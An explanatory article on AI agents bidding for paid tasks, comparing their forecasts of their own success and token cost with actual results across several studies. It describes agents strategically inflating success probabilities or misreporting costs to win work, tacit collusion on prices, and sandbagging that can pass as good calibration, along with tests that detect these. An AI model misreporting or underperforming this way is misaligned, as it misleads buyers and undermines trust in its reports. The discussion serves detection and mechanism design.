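# Honest Reporting of Capability and Cost When AI Agents Bid for Tasks

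## How AI agents bid for tasks and what they can misreport

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by editing files, running code or searching the web. A buyer, human or AI, can assign a task to one agent by a fixed rule, or ask several agents what they would charge and how likely they are to succeed, then choose based on their answers. Economists call the second method a procurement auction, or reverse auction, in which sellers compete for work and low prices win. Each bidding agent has an operator, the person or firm that deploys it and keeps its profit, and a provider, the company that supplies the underlying model. One operator may run several agents, and many operators may rent the same model.

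Public bodies have long bought roads and supplies by auction, but for a ten-dollar job, collecting quotes would have cost more than it saved. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents change this because they can request and compare many quotes in parallel far more cheaply than a human can. The buyer still has to choose before there is any work to inspect, so a good choice depends on accurate quotes.

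### From announcement to payment

The procedure is older than language models. Smith (1980) designed it in *The Contract Net Protocol* for networks of computers that had to divide up work without a central controller. A computer with a task, the manager, broadcasts an announcement with four parts: who may bid, a short description of the task, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements and bid on the most suitable one. The manager ranks the bids and sends an award. The winner does the work and sends back a report. It may also split the task and announce the pieces for other computers to bid on. Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Managers without sensors look for sensor stations, and each station's bid gives its position and the name and type of its sensors.

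That bid contains no price. The machines cooperate on one problem and earn nothing from a contract, so none of them gains by exaggerating. A manager that already knows which machine it wants can skip the bidding and send what Smith calls a directed contract. FIPA, a standards body for agent software, later standardised the protocol. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) points out that the protocol is difficult to apply to language models because their skills are hard to define exactly and do not work every time. A sensor station can list exactly which sensors it has, whereas "can fix bugs in Python" does not specify which bugs or how reliably.

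In the marketplaces of 2026, agents bid for paid work. NEAR AI, a company that combines AI agents with a cryptocurrency network, runs one that The Cryptonomist (2026) covered in early February. NEAR AI's *Agent Market Skill*, the instruction file that agents read to use the market, describes the steps. The buyer posts a job with a budget and a deadline. An agent's bid consists of a price, a delivery time and a free-text proposal that only the buyer can see. When the buyer picks a bid, the bid amount goes into escrow until the job is settled. The agent submits its work and receives the money if the buyer accepts it. If the buyer does not review the work within 24 hours, the system automatically opens a dispute, and according to NEAR AI (2026), a separate AI agent hears both sides and rules.

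The bid has no field for a success probability, so an agent can boast in its proposal without committing to a number that a buyer could later check against its results.

### Bids, listings and central assignment

Many so-called agent marketplaces involve no competing bids. The crypto exchange OKX launched a marketplace in beta on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes builders listing agents at prices they set themselves, and agents posting work and paying on delivery. OKX (2026) describes the step between posting and delivery as negotiation, and has evaluator agents vote on disputes. This resembles a shop with haggling more than an auction. NEAR's market also has a listing mode for "instant jobs", in which the platform matches a listed service to the task without bidding. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard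 for communication between agents, includes "Agent Cards", files in which agents advertise their skills. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Agent Exchange* that Salesforce's AgentExchange offers pre-built components and that humans still make the decisions.

Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use central assignment, in which a controlling program splits the job and hands out the parts without collecting prices from the workers. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a benchmark of how well models can assess themselves as bidders, contrasts this arrangement with a market. Some research systems use auction terms for an arrangement close to central assignment. *Agora* (2026) collects each agent's stated confidence, corrects it, and then computes the "bid" from the corrected confidence and a weighted cost, so the agent never names a price. *IEMAS* (2026) falls between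 central assignment and a market. Agents submit private asking prices and clients submit private valuations, while the platform predicts each agent's cost, speed and performance.

Agents set their own prices on NEAR's market and on OpenTask, a smaller marketplace whose instructions tell agents to state an approach, assumptions, verification steps, a price and a delivery time. They also set their own prices in two research simulations. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) puts 25 agents from five model families into a market where each agent both posts tasks and bids on other agents' tasks. Bids are sealed, so rivals cannot see them, and each contains a price and a free-text proposal. The winner pays for its own computing. The poster inspects the result without seeing its benchmark score, then pays between half and all of the bid. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar,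 2025) simulates a gig market in which a fixed formula weighs each agent's price against its public reputation.

Bids include a success rate less often than a price. Yang and colleagues illustrate their proposed exchange with three agent teams bidding on a business trip, each giving a travel cost, a success rate and a fee. They add that agents should have no incentive to misrepresent capabilities or overstate costs, a design requirement that is hard to meet.

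### Three agents and one ten-dollar task

Suppose a finished task is worth $10 to the buyer, and three agents could attempt it. An agent's surplus is the task's value to the buyer times the agent's probability of success, minus the agent's cost. This is the total expected gain to the buyer and the agent, and the price determines how they split it.

| Agent | Cost | Success probability | Surplus | Break-even bid if paid only on success |
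|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 0.90 | $7.00 | $2.22 |
| B | $1 | 0.60 | $5.00 | $1.67 |
| C | $3 | 0.95 | $6.50 | $3.16 |

The last column follows from each agent's average profit. An agent with cost *c* and success probability *p* that is paid its bid *b* only when the work succeeds earns *pb* − *c* on average, so it breaks even at *b* = *c*/*p*. B spends $1 on every attempt and is paid for six in ten, so it has to bid $1.67 to break even.

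Overstated competence and underbidding are therefore linked. If B estimates its own success probability at 0.95, it asks $1 / 0.95 = $1.05. It still succeeds only 60% of the time, so it takes in an average of 63 cents per task and loses 37 cents. The buyer sees a very competitive offer but cannot tell from the price alone whether the agent is efficient or overconfident.

How much B's bid depends on its estimate of its own chance of success varies with the contract. With a flat fee, payable whether or not the work succeeds, the break-even bid is just the cost, so the estimate doesn't affect it. *Diagon*'s contract lies between a flat fee and payment only for success. If the poster pays in full for good work and half for failed work, B breaks even at $1.25. Fradkin and Krishnan add a penalty for failure, which makes the break-even bid (*c* + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*. With a $2 penalty, B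 should ask $3.00 and A $2.44, so A's bid is now the lower one. An overconfident B would ask $1.16 and lose $1.11 per task on average.

The buyer also needs a rule for setting the price. Under the first-price rule, which NEAR's market uses, the buyer pays the winning agent the amount it bid. An agent that bids its break-even price earns nothing on average, so agents add a margin. The best margin depends on what rivals will bid.

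Under the second-price rule, the buyer pays the winner the best losing bid. If all three agents bid their break-even prices and the lowest price wins, B wins with a bid of $1.67 and receives A's $2.22 whenever it succeeds, for an average profit of 33 cents. B's bid determines whether it wins but doesn't affect how much it is paid.

A rule is truthful, or what economists call incentive compatible, if a bidder that knows its own cost and success probability does best by reporting them accurately. Such a rule removes the reason to lie, but it doesn't correct an agent's mistakes about its own cost or success probability. Proofs of which price rules are truthful come later.

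In tacit collusion, bidders keep prices up without any agreement or message because each expects the others to cut their prices if it cuts its own. A, B and C might all keep asking $6 for this reason.

In this example, the agent with the lowest break-even bid also has the lowest surplus. A buyer who looks only at price hires B and gives up $2 of surplus compared with hiring A. The buyer therefore has good reason to consider success probabilities, but using them to choose a winner gives agents a reason to inflate them.

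### Error, strategy and habit

A report can be false because the agent does not know the truth. B's 0.95 may be its honest best estimate. The six models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested were bad at forecasting both their success and their computing use. Underestimates also do damage. If A puts its success probability at 0.6, it asks for $3.33, which is more than C asks for, and loses work that it should have won.

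A report can also be false because the agent profits from lying. Suppose the buyer gives the job to the agent with the highest stated surplus and pays its stated cost plus a small fixed margin, whether or not it succeeds. B can overtake A by claiming a success probability above 0.8, and it loses nothing by doing so. A could also misreport its cost as $2.49 instead of $2, still beat C's stated surplus of $6.50, and keep the extra 49 cents.

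An agent may also misreport out of habit. If its training rewarded winning jobs, it may bid low or overstate its abilities even when doing so loses money. Selection among agents could have the same effect without any training. Every six rounds, *Diagon* removes the poorest agent and copies the richest, so a bidding style that once made money can spread through the population and persist after the rules change.

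There is little evidence that agents underbid out of habit. The closest comes from Chiu and colleagues, who ran eight language models for 100 rounds in their simulated gig market under flat fees. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, 15.0%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the posted budget. GPT-5 took 14.2%, with winning bids that averaged 74%. This shows that aggressive underbidding can win, but not why the model does it, because the experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training. It also does not show that agents bid below cost, because the simulation adds up an agent's fees without subtracting the cost of doing the work.

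Changing the rules helps to distinguish strategy from habit. When Chiu and colleagues revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and prices kept falling. When the researchers tied pay to the quality of the work, agents spent more rounds improving their skills. This behaviour looks like strategy because it changed with the payoffs, as a fixed habit would not. Fradkin and Krishnan asked models for a forecast with no contract to win, so the misjudgements they found are hard to attribute to strategy, though they could be error or habit.

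These kinds of misreporting have different remedies. An agent that misreports by mistake may improve when it sees its own track record, and one that misreports strategically may improve when the payment rule changes. An agent that underbids out of habit may not respond to either remedy.

### When asking beats always using the best agent

The buyer can avoid these problems by sending A every task, but Fradkin and Krishnan give a simple model of when asking for bids does better. The model has two agents, one more capable and more expensive. Each task has a difficulty, and each agent's fit with a particular task varies by chance. The buyer knows only the averages. Each agent learns its own fit before bidding, so it knows whether it can do the task. Agents that cannot do it don't bid, and the job goes to the cheaper of those that can.

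With A and B as the two agents, and their successes independent, always using A yields $7 per task. Running both in parallel succeeds 96% of the time but costs $3, which leaves $6.60. The auction uses B on the 60% of tasks B can do, and A on those that only A can do:

0.6 × ($10 − $1) + 0.4 × 0.9 × ($10 − $2) = $8.28

The auction's extra $1.28 per task over always using A comes from three cases. In 54 tasks out of 100, both agents can do the work, and using B saves $1 each time. In 6, only B can, and the auction gains $9 where A would have wasted $2. In 4, neither can, and the auction avoids spending $2 on A. If A can do every task B can, the advantage shrinks to 80 cents.

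The advantage disappears without the private knowledge. If A can report only "90%" for every task and B only "60%", the buyer learns nothing beyond what past results already showed, and should use A each time. Fradkin and Krishnan's condition is that an agent's signal about the task adds information to the buyer's own, which does not require perfect foresight.

Fradkin and Krishnan argue that testing the few leading models would not tell a buyer enough, for two reasons. Even a well-known model's success on a specific task is hard to predict from outside, and a bidding agent also has tools, an execution environment and information supplied by its operator, much of which an outside buyer cannot see. The second reason seems stronger, and it applies best to open markets, because a firm that assigns work among its own agents can already see most of these things.

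Querying agents before assigning tasks also uses tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. *Agora* needs one confidence query for every eligible pair of task and agent. In Fradkin and Krishnan's trial on 50 programming tasks, a bidding system with six models used 5.82 million tokens, against 4.37 million for a single model working alone, partly because several models read each task before it was awarded. They then replaced the bidding rule with a central router, a model that read the tasks and assigned the workers directly. The system solved 27 tasks with the router and 23 with bidding. But the same bidding set-up had solved 29 in an earlier run, so a gap of four tasks is weak evidence about which method is better. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the bidding system's earlier lead over the single model, 29 tasks to 24, mainly to the mix of models rather than the bids.

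## Measuring how well agents predict their own success and cost

A buyer's gain from asking for bids depends on how well agents can predict their own success on a particular task. Researchers test this by asking an agent for a forecast, letting it attempt the task, and comparing the forecast with the result. Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model a software problem and the commands that would test the fix. They then asked it to estimate the probability that it would complete the task correctly in one attempt and the number of tokens the attempt would use.

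The agent must give its forecast before it does the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, let the forecasting agent read the code but not change or run it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched off hidden reasoning on short programming tasks because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

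Researchers should test a model under the same conditions they described when asking it to predict its success. Fradkin and Krishnan took their success records from runs in which models could use a command line, see test results and revise their work over many turns. A model asked about "one attempt" may have assumed a much more limited process. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 tasks with those tools, but only 24 of the same 50 in a set-up that accepted one patch per attempt.

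One run of a task is little evidence of whether an agent's forecast was accurate, because an agent that gives itself an 80% chance and fails may still have estimated its chances correctly. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran each task 32 times. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both put their chances of success at 88%, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times and GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. Researchers who run each task only once have to judge forecasts by averaging over many tasks instead.

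### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose an agent states probability *pᵢ* for task *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score is the average squared gap over *n* tasks:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

A lower Brier score is better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows why squaring the error matters. If the true chance of success is *q* and the agent states *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The payments discussed later, which reward accurate probabilities, use the same property.

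A Brier score is hard to read alone, because very easy tasks produce low scores for almost anyone. Skill compares it with the score of a forecaster who knows only the agent's pass rate *r* and states that number every time:

Skill = 1 − Brier score / (*r*(1 − *r*))

With positive skill, the agent's forecasts beat simply quoting its pass rate.

Expected calibration error measures how closely an agent's stated probabilities of success match how often it succeeds. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of tasks solved. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin.

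Discrimination is the ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-monitoring, calls this ability sensitivity and keeps it separate from calibration.

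Agent B from the ten-dollar task solves six tasks in ten. One version of B states a 60% chance of success every time. A second, overconfident version states 90% on six tasks, of which it solves five, and 70% on the other four, of which it solves one. Its squared gaps are 0.01 for each of the five successes at 90%, 0.81 for the failure at 90%, 0.09 for the success at 70%, and 0.49 for each of the three failures at 70%. They add up to 2.42, and dividing by the ten tasks gives a Brier score of 0.242.

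| Forecasts from B | Average stated | Brier score | Skill | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% on six tasks, 70% on four | 82% | 0.242 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| The same, corrected to 83% and 25% | 60% | 0.158 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.79 |

The overconfident version of B overstates its chances by 22 points and has slightly negative skill, but its forecasts are worth more to the buyer than a constant 60%. Suppose A has a 90% chance of success on every task, which gives a surplus of $7.00. If B always states 60%, the buyer should use A every time. With the overconfident version, a buyer that has seen enough past results knows that B succeeds on 83% of the tasks where it states 90%, for a surplus of $7.33, and on 25% of those where it states 70%, for a surplus of $1.50. Giving B the tasks where it states 90% and A the rest raises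 the average surplus to $7.20.

Discrimination therefore matters more than average confidence for choosing among agents. A buyer with good records can correct for an average that is too high, but not for forecasts that fail to distinguish tasks the agent will complete from tasks it won't. Average confidence matters most when agents have no record, because the one that exaggerates most then looks best.

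### Six models on 93 tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models in April 2026 on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works.

| Model | Pass rate | Average stated | Gap in points | Skill | Tokens used | Tokens forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6% | 92.9% | +12.3 | −0.111 | 56,000 | 1,800 |
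| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | −4.1 | +0.060 | 35,800 | 14,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | −1.6 | +0.018 | 53,100 | 18,300 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −13.3 | −0.111 | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −17.4 | −0.195 | 25,000 | 2,900 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −13.9 | −0.305 | 28,300 | 2,600 |

The pass rates lie within about five points of each other, but the average stated probabilities span more than 31 points. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, so a buyer that ranked them by stated probability would have learned nothing about which was better.

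Only the two Claude models beat a forecaster who quoted each model's overall pass rate for every task. Their positive skill shows some discrimination, since forecasts without any can at best tie. For the other four, part of the Brier score comes from forecasts being too high or too low on average. Shifting all of a model's forecasts by the same amount would remove that part, bringing Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-pro to a skill of roughly zero and GPT-5-mini to about −0.2. Fradkin and Krishnan do not report AUROC, and low skill can hide useful discrimination, as with B, but these four models' forecasts seem to have done little to separate the tasks they passed from those they failed.

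All six models underestimated their token use. GPT-5.2-pro forecast two-thirds of what it used, and Gemini 3 Pro about a thirtieth. The per-model figures are the best guide to the size of the error, because the paper gives two conflicting medians for the overall ratio of forecast to actual tokens, 0.02 and 0.19. Some of the shortfall may arise because Fradkin and Krishnan described a single attempt but measured many-turn runs.

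They then simulated auctions, converting each forecast into a break-even bid for a contract that pays on success and charges $2 for failure. Each auction had only one bidder and a secret maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1. The model won if its bid was below the maximum, and the buyer then paid the maximum.

Gemini 3 Pro won 84.6% of these auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they had the same pass rate. The difference came almost entirely from the probabilities of success they stated. A bidder that states 92.9% needs about 15 cents plus token costs to cover the risk of the penalty, so it wins about 85% of the draws. A bidder that states less than two-thirds needs more than $1 and can never win. The models' actual pass rate would justify a bid of 48 cents plus token costs, which would win about half the time. Gemini 3 Pro bid too low because it was overconfident, and GPT-5.2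 bid too high because it was underconfident.

Gemini 3 Pro also made the largest profit, 30.3 cents per task, compared with 39.1 cents for a bidder that knew which tasks it could solve. GPT-5.2 made 0.6 cents out of a possible 38.5. However, Gemini's profit looks too high under the stated rules, so the win rates are firmer evidence than the profits. A bidder that wins 84.6% of such draws receives at most about 58 cents per successful job on average. To make 30.3 cents per task after penalties, Gemini would have to complete more than 90% of the jobs it won, which is unlikely for a model with an 80.6% pass rate and negative skill.

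### Harder tasks and newer models

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about a hundred lines across four files. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents running on the same model forecast the result beforehand and reviewed the finished patch afterwards.

| Model | Solved | Stated before | AUROC before | Stated after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
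| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

Claude Opus 4.5, which was in both studies, succeeded on 80.6% of the easier tasks but only 27% of the harder ones, while its average forecast fell only from 76.5% to 64%. GPT-5.2's forecasts were 17 points too low on the easier tasks, and its coding variant's were 35 points too high on the harder ones. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and tools.

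In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern within a single experiment. They gave three open-weight models two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 overstated its chances by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. A buyer therefore cannot correct an agent's forecasts by subtracting a fixed number. A correction learned from GPT-5.2 on easy tasks could even adjust forecasts in the wrong direction on hard ones.

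GLM-5.2 was the best calibrated of the three, with a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier set, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. It is one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, but the leading closed models of late 2026 may make larger or smaller errors.

More capable models are not reliably better at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at this discrimination, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. On Kaddour and colleagues' harder tasks, discrimination was weak enough that chance could explain much of it. The 95% confidence interval for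 GPT-5.2-Codex's discrimination before the attempt runs from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.75.

### Track records, experience and review

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent how it has done before. Fradkin and Krishnan added a short history card before the same question. The card listed the model's pass rate on the other tasks in the set, its average stated probability of success, and how far it had underestimated its token use. If the set included at least five other tasks from the same software project, the card also listed the results for that project. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed a pass rate of 81.5%, an average stated probability of 76.6%, and token use 2.4 times its estimates.

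With the cards, calibration error across the six models fell from 0.107 to 0.062, and the average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual pass rate of 79.0%. Average profit in the simulated auctions hardly changed, going from 8.5 cents per task to 8.2, because the forecasts were still no better than quoting the overall pass rate for every task. Their skill improved from −0.107 to −0.022 but stayed below zero. The models learned their average pass rate, which a buyer that keeps records could have calculated itself, but not which tasks they would fail.

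Direct experience of failure has a similar effect on some models and almost none on others. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half, and left the earlier contracts and results in view. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by becoming more cautious rather than by picking better tasks. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but every model still overstated its chances after nine contracts.

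Asking agents to update their forecasts as they work helps less than one might expect. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten OpenAI and Claude models for a new forecast after every tool call on longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but the drop was similar for successful and failed attempts. A buyer that cancelled jobs when confidence fell would therefore have stopped jobs that were going to succeed as well as jobs that were going to fail.

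For all three models Kaddour and colleagues tested, forecasts from reviewing the finished patch had lower AUROC than forecasts made before the attempt, though the differences were within the margin of error. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. For GPT, the instruction lowered forecasts by about the same amount on good and bad patches. Applying a simple statistical correction to the ordinary review's forecasts instead reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01 without changing the ranking of patches.

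The wording of a self-assessment question may also affect how well a model predicts its success. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to rate their confidence, their ability to answer a question and the effort it required. After the models had answered, their effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure better than their confidence ratings did. In a separate test, models could skip hard questions before trying them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could choose, it got 35.2% of its chosen questions right after considering its confidence and 39.4% after considering the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed. The questions mostly had short answers, so the method still needs testing on long jobs.

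Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success more directly. Hathidara rewarded Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, for forecasts that matched the eventual outcome of its attempts at simulated household tasks. This training cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The first ability is the useful one for bidding, because the agent has to name its price before the attempt begins.

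Some of the missing information may already exist inside the model. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that signals from models' internal activity predicted success better than the probabilities the models assigned to their output, in all nine combinations of model and environment tested. However, those signals arise while the agent is doing the task, and a buyer that rents a closed model cannot inspect them.

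### Forecasting token cost

The cost of an agent's work is hard to predict, even for someone who knows the agent well. At each step, the agent sends the accumulated conversation back to the model, so an early detour makes every later step more expensive. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks. On average, the most expensive run of a task used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many.

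The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each could explore the code before estimating how many tokens it would use, and all underestimated. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. Such forecasts might help a buyer spot unusually expensive jobs, but they are a poor basis for a fixed price.

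Producing an estimate also costs money. The estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2, 32% as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. If several agents have to prepare estimates before each award, the buyer could easily spend more on estimates than it gains from choosing a better agent.

Since cost varies from run to run, a range is more informative than a single number. In September 2026, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (*TokenCast*, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.2-3B for ranges that should contain the true token count 90% of the time. The ranges the agents gave before starting work contained it 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a statistical model trained on past runs contained it 82.0% of the time but were about twice as wide.

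Before work began, the trained model's single-number forecasts were only slightly better than the agent's own. For GPT-5.4 on software tasks, the model's average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent. Once work was under way, the model's average error fell to 80,000, while the agent's was 126,000. In an auction, the agent commits to a price before most of that improvement occurs.

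### Telling error from strategy

In the forecasting tests, stating a higher probability of success did not win a model any work, so the gaps between forecasts and results are hard to attribute to strategy. A higher stated probability could help a model win tasks in Fradkin and Krishnan's separate live routing trial, but they used that trial to compare ways of assigning tasks and did not measure how much the models exaggerated to win.

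A tester can measure how much a stake changes an agent's forecasts by asking it about the same tasks with and without one. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60%. It states 75% when nothing depends on the answer, and 95% when the highest stated probability wins the contract. The first 15 points of overstatement are error or habit, and the other 20 are a response to the stake. Each question needs a fresh session so that the agent does not copy its earlier answer. The version without a stake should still describe a contract, but award it by lottery, because mentioning a job might itself change the answer. The tester can then reverse the incentive, for instance by paying more for tasks that the agent rates as difficult. A strategic agent should now lower its forecasts, while an honest but overconfident one should keep giving the same numbers.

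An agent's choices can also help show whether it believes the probabilities it states. An agent that expects to succeed 90% of the time should accept a contract that pays $1 for success and charges $1 for failure. If it states 90% in a bid but declines that contract, it probably does not believe that figure. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions broadly fitted their stated probabilities, though the models were somewhat risk-averse. This supports the view that their overconfidence was a mistake rather than a misreport. However, the models gave the forecast and the decision together, so they may just have kept the two consistent.

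When payment depends on success, agents can also understate their chance of succeeding to justify a higher price. The GPT models' low forecasts on the 93 software tasks are weak evidence of this, because the models gained nothing from forecasting low and their forecasts may have been based on poorer tools than they received.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to catch by comparing forecasts with results. An agent that predicts a 50% success rate and then fails half the tasks on purpose looks perfectly calibrated. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model aiming for a specific low score must know which tasks it would otherwise solve. An overconfident model would fail some tasks deliberately and others by accident, so it would score below its target. They expect the shortfall to be large enough to detect in the models they tested, but better self-knowledge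 would make it smaller. A tester can also compare the agent's results with those of the same model, using the same tools, on similar tasks where it gains nothing by failing.

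## Deciding what bidders report and what the buyer estimates

Agents forecast their own success and cost poorly, so a buyer has to decide which numbers to take from the bidders and which to estimate itself. The main options differ in what an agent can misreport, what the buyer can check afterwards, and how much work it takes to collect the information.

| What the bidder submits | What it can misreport | What the buyer can check later | Cost of collecting it |
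|---|---|---|---|
| A price | Its cost | Whether the work passed, but not the cost | One number, once the agent has read the task |
| A price and a success probability | Its cost and its chance of success | The probability, over many tasks | One more number |
| A plan that the buyer scores | Its ability to carry out the plan | Whether it followed the plan and succeeded | Writing and judging every plan |
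| Success probabilities at several budgets | Any point on the schedule | Only the budget the buyer chose | Several forecasts per task |
| Its cost, while the buyer estimates quality | Its cost | The buyer's own estimates, against results | Past results for every agent |

A buyer can learn little about quality from price alone. Under a contract that pays only on success, agent A from the ten-dollar example, which has a cost of $2 and a 90% chance of success, breaks even with a bid of $2.22. So does an agent with a cost of $1.11 and a 50% chance of success. The surplus is $7.00 with A but only $3.89 with the other agent.

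Fradkin and Krishnan suggest asking bidders for a schedule of success probabilities at different budgets, because agents often do better when they can spend more. Suppose A could reach 60% for $1, 90% for $2 and 94% for $4. The surpluses are $5.00, $7.00 and $5.40, so the buyer should choose the $2 attempt. Fradkin and Krishnan do not develop the idea, and a schedule would require more forecasts from agents that already struggle to predict a single success rate and token count.

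### Correcting stated confidence

*Agora* asks models for a success probability but does not take the answer at face value. A planning model splits a question into parts, and each candidate model rates its confidence in handling a part from 0 to 1. The system finds similar tasks in a collection of public benchmarks and adjusts the stated number to match how often answers given with that confidence were right. If it also learns which of its recent answers were correct, it adjusts the numbers again to fit those results. It then computes a score:

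Score = (corrected confidence)^γ − β × cost

The cost combines token prices and speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much it matters. The exponent γ is at most 1, and lower values make small differences between high confidences count for less. The model with the highest score gets the work.

For the ten-dollar task, if γ = 1 and costs are scaled so that C's $3 counts as 1, setting β to 0.3 gives A a score of 0.70, C 0.65 and B 0.50. Each score is the agent's surplus in dollars divided by ten. *Agora* uses β = 0.001 for its main results. At that setting C wins, and the buyer gets 50 cents less surplus than it would from A. The main results therefore measure accuracy, with almost no weight on cost.

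| Benchmark | Single model | Auction with stated confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

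Without the correction, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks, because overconfident models won work they could not do. With it, the auction beat the single model on all five, but only part of the gain came from bidding. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into parts had already raised accuracy to 70.0%. The auction raised it to 71.9% with feedback from the answer key, but only to 70.7% without it. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the auction solved one more problem than splitting alone did.

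SPIQA gives better evidence for the auction, because the benchmark itself separates finding the right material from reasoning about it. Grok was better at finding material and Qwen at strict reasoning, and the auction assigned each model the kind of work it did better. A buyer that had measured these strengths could have achieved some of the gain by assigning tasks with a fixed rule.

The platform controls the models in *Agora*, and they earn nothing by winning. An independent operator could find the stated number that gets the highest corrected value and state it for every task. Feedback would eventually lower that corrected value to the agent's average success rate, which the buyer could have calculated without asking the agent.

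### Letting the platform predict quality

The buyer can avoid relying on bidders' inflated forecasts by making its own predictions. In *IEMAS*, the platform predicts an agent's speed, cost and answer quality from the length of the request, the agent's current workload, and how much of the conversation the agent has stored from earlier turns. It updates these predictions after every job and can start with a new agent by sending it a few practice conversations.

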